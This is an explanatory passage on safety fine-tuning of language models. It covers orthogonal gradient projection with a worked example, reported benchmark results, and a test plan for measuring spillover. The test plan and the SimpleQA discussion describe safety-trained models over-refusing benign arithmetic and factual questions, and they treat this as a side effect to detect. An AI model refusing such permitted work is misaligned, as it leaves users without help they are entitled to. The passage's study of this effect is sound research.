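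Mixing safety examples into the general training data is the safer default for a developer who controls the whole training run. A developer who has only a finished chat model needs a separate safety training stage, and can either include general examples in it or restrict the weight updates.

### Orthogonal gradient projection

Orthogonal gradient projection, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* introduced in February 2026, removes the part of each safety update that would affect chosen general abilities. It works as follows:

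1. Choose a small reference set for each ability to protect. The main experiments use 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
2. Compute the average loss gradient on a batch from each set.
3. Turn these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, and make them the columns of a matrix U. They span a low-rank subspace, here with only two dimensions.
4. Compute the safety gradient g and subtract the part that lies in the subspace.
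5. Update the weights with what remains, and recompute U every few steps.

The projected gradient and the update are

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg)

θ ← θ − ηg̃

Here Uᵀg measures how far g points along each protected direction, and multiplying by U turns those measurements back into a gradient.

#### An example with two weights

Suppose the reference gradient is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the protected direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). Let the safety gradient be g = (2, −4). Its component along u is

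0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−4) = −2

The part to remove is −2u = (−1.2, −1.6), which leaves g̃ = (3.2, −2.4). With step size 0.1, the one-step formula predicts these changes:

| | Step | Change in safety loss | Change in reference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | (−0.20, +0.40) | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Projected update | (−0.32, +0.24) | −1.6 | 0 |

The projected update keeps 80 percent of the safety improvement and, to first order, does not damage the reference ability. If the safety gradient pointed almost entirely along u, little of it would remain after projection, and the model would learn safety slowly.

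#### Reported results

The next table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B after SFT. Higher is better in every column. StrongREJECT measures resistance to jailbreaks, SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts, and AdvGLUE contains language tasks with deliberately misleading wording.

| Training | StrongREJECT | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
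| Safety data | 90.5 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| Safety and general data | 70.4 | 3.5 | 69.9 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| Safety data with projection | 87.4 | 3.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 69.7 |

Projection recovered most of the loss on IFEval and all of it on SimpleQA, but lowered safety by 3 points. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour 49 minutes without it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general data. Projection helped Llama 3.1 8B less, recovering about 3 of the 10 points lost on IFEval. The study reports no error bars.

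It also doesn't measure over-refusal, because its XSTest score counts only refusals of harmful prompts. Refusals may explain part of the SimpleQA result. If the safety-trained model had started declining factual questions, reference examples that answer questions would help keep it answering. Consistent with this, 200 arithmetic problems worked nearly as well as a reference set, restoring SimpleQA to 3.4 even though they contain no obscure facts.

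#### What projection cannot protect

Projection protects only abilities that depend on the reference directions. AdvGLUE scores fell by 8 points with or without projection, while general data preserved most of the score. When helpful answers were the only reference, the SimpleQA score recovered only to 1.2. Each reference gradient is an average, so an update can make some reference examples worse and others better without the method detecting it.

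Protecting near inputs this way could be difficult. A developer could use contrast examples as a reference set, but their gradients overlap with those of harmful requests, so projection might remove much of what teaches the model to refuse. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The guarantee also covers only first-order effects. Suppose the reference loss in the two-weight example has a curvature of 2 in every direction. The projected step then raises that loss by 0.16, and a second step in the same direction raises it by another 0.48, because the reference gradient has changed and u is out of date. Recomputing U reduces this error. In the SFT experiments, the model scored 3.6 on SimpleQA when U was never more than 30 steps old, and 1.0 when U stayed fixed throughout training.

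The optimizer can also weaken the guarantee. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so it would turn the projected step into (−0.1, +0.1) and raise the reference loss by 0.1.

A related method uses a layer's inputs instead of its gradients to restrict weight changes. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, collect a layer's inputs on general text in a matrix K and allow only weight changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. The layer then gives the same outputs for those inputs however large the change is. Real inputs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so the method ignores the directions in which they vary least, which makes the protection approximate. Niu and colleagues report almost no loss on seven tests of general ability, but this method also depends on what the general text covers.

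### A test plan for a new safety set

The following plan tests whether a safety set has spillover and, if so, which examples cause it:

1. **Choose the test inputs.** Use a few hundred contrast prompts as near inputs and at least 1,000 arithmetic, coding and factual questions as far ones, none of them from the training data. Let the model write full responses, and record refusals, missing answers and mistakes separately. Rate its conduct on ordinary chats as well.
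2. **Vary the dose.** Train with no safety examples, a quarter of the planned number, the planned number and twice that number. Keep the ordinary data the same.
3. **Repeat each dose** with at least three random seeds.
4. **Add a replacement control.** Replace the planned safety examples with equally many ordinary ones whose responses come from the same teacher model, again with three seeds.
5. **Run attribution once.** On a model trained with the planned dose, rank the safety examples by how much they raise the preference for refusing on half of the far inputs.
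6. **Check the ranking by retraining.** Remove the top tenth of the safety examples, and compare the result with removing a random tenth of them. Use three seeds for each, and test on the other half of the far inputs.

The plan takes 21 training runs, or a little over five days on 32 GPUs at the speed reported for the smaller Tülu 3 model. If no far result changes in the first four steps, the developer can skip the last two and save six runs.

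Published studies support several of these steps. Bianchi and colleagues varied the dose, Lambert and colleagues measured differences between seeds, and Luo and colleagues compared targeted changes to the data with random ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues used a control with ordinary training data, but they studied beneficial behavior, not refusals. The plan as a whole is inferred from studies of other behaviors, as is the use of attribution to trace refusals of far inputs. The numbers of prompts and seeds are judgments about what is practical.

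A far result should count as spillover if it meets three conditions:

- The models with the planned dose differ from the replacement controls by more than a threshold chosen in advance.
- The difference is at least twice its standard error.
- The effect generally grows with the dose.

Suppose the threshold for refusals is 0.5 percentage points. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, the three control models refuse 0, 1 and 2, while the three models trained with the planned dose of safety data refuse 9, 14 and 16. The average refusal rates differ by 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.2. If the models trained with a quarter of the dose refuse about 4 problems, the increase counts as spillover. It still counts if the retraining check fails, because many interchangeable examples could be causing the increase.

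Suppose accuracy on a coding test is 0.4 points lower than in the controls, with a standard error of 0.7. That difference doesn't count as spillover, but a small effect is still possible. The developer can conclude only that a loss of more than about 1.8 points is unlikely.
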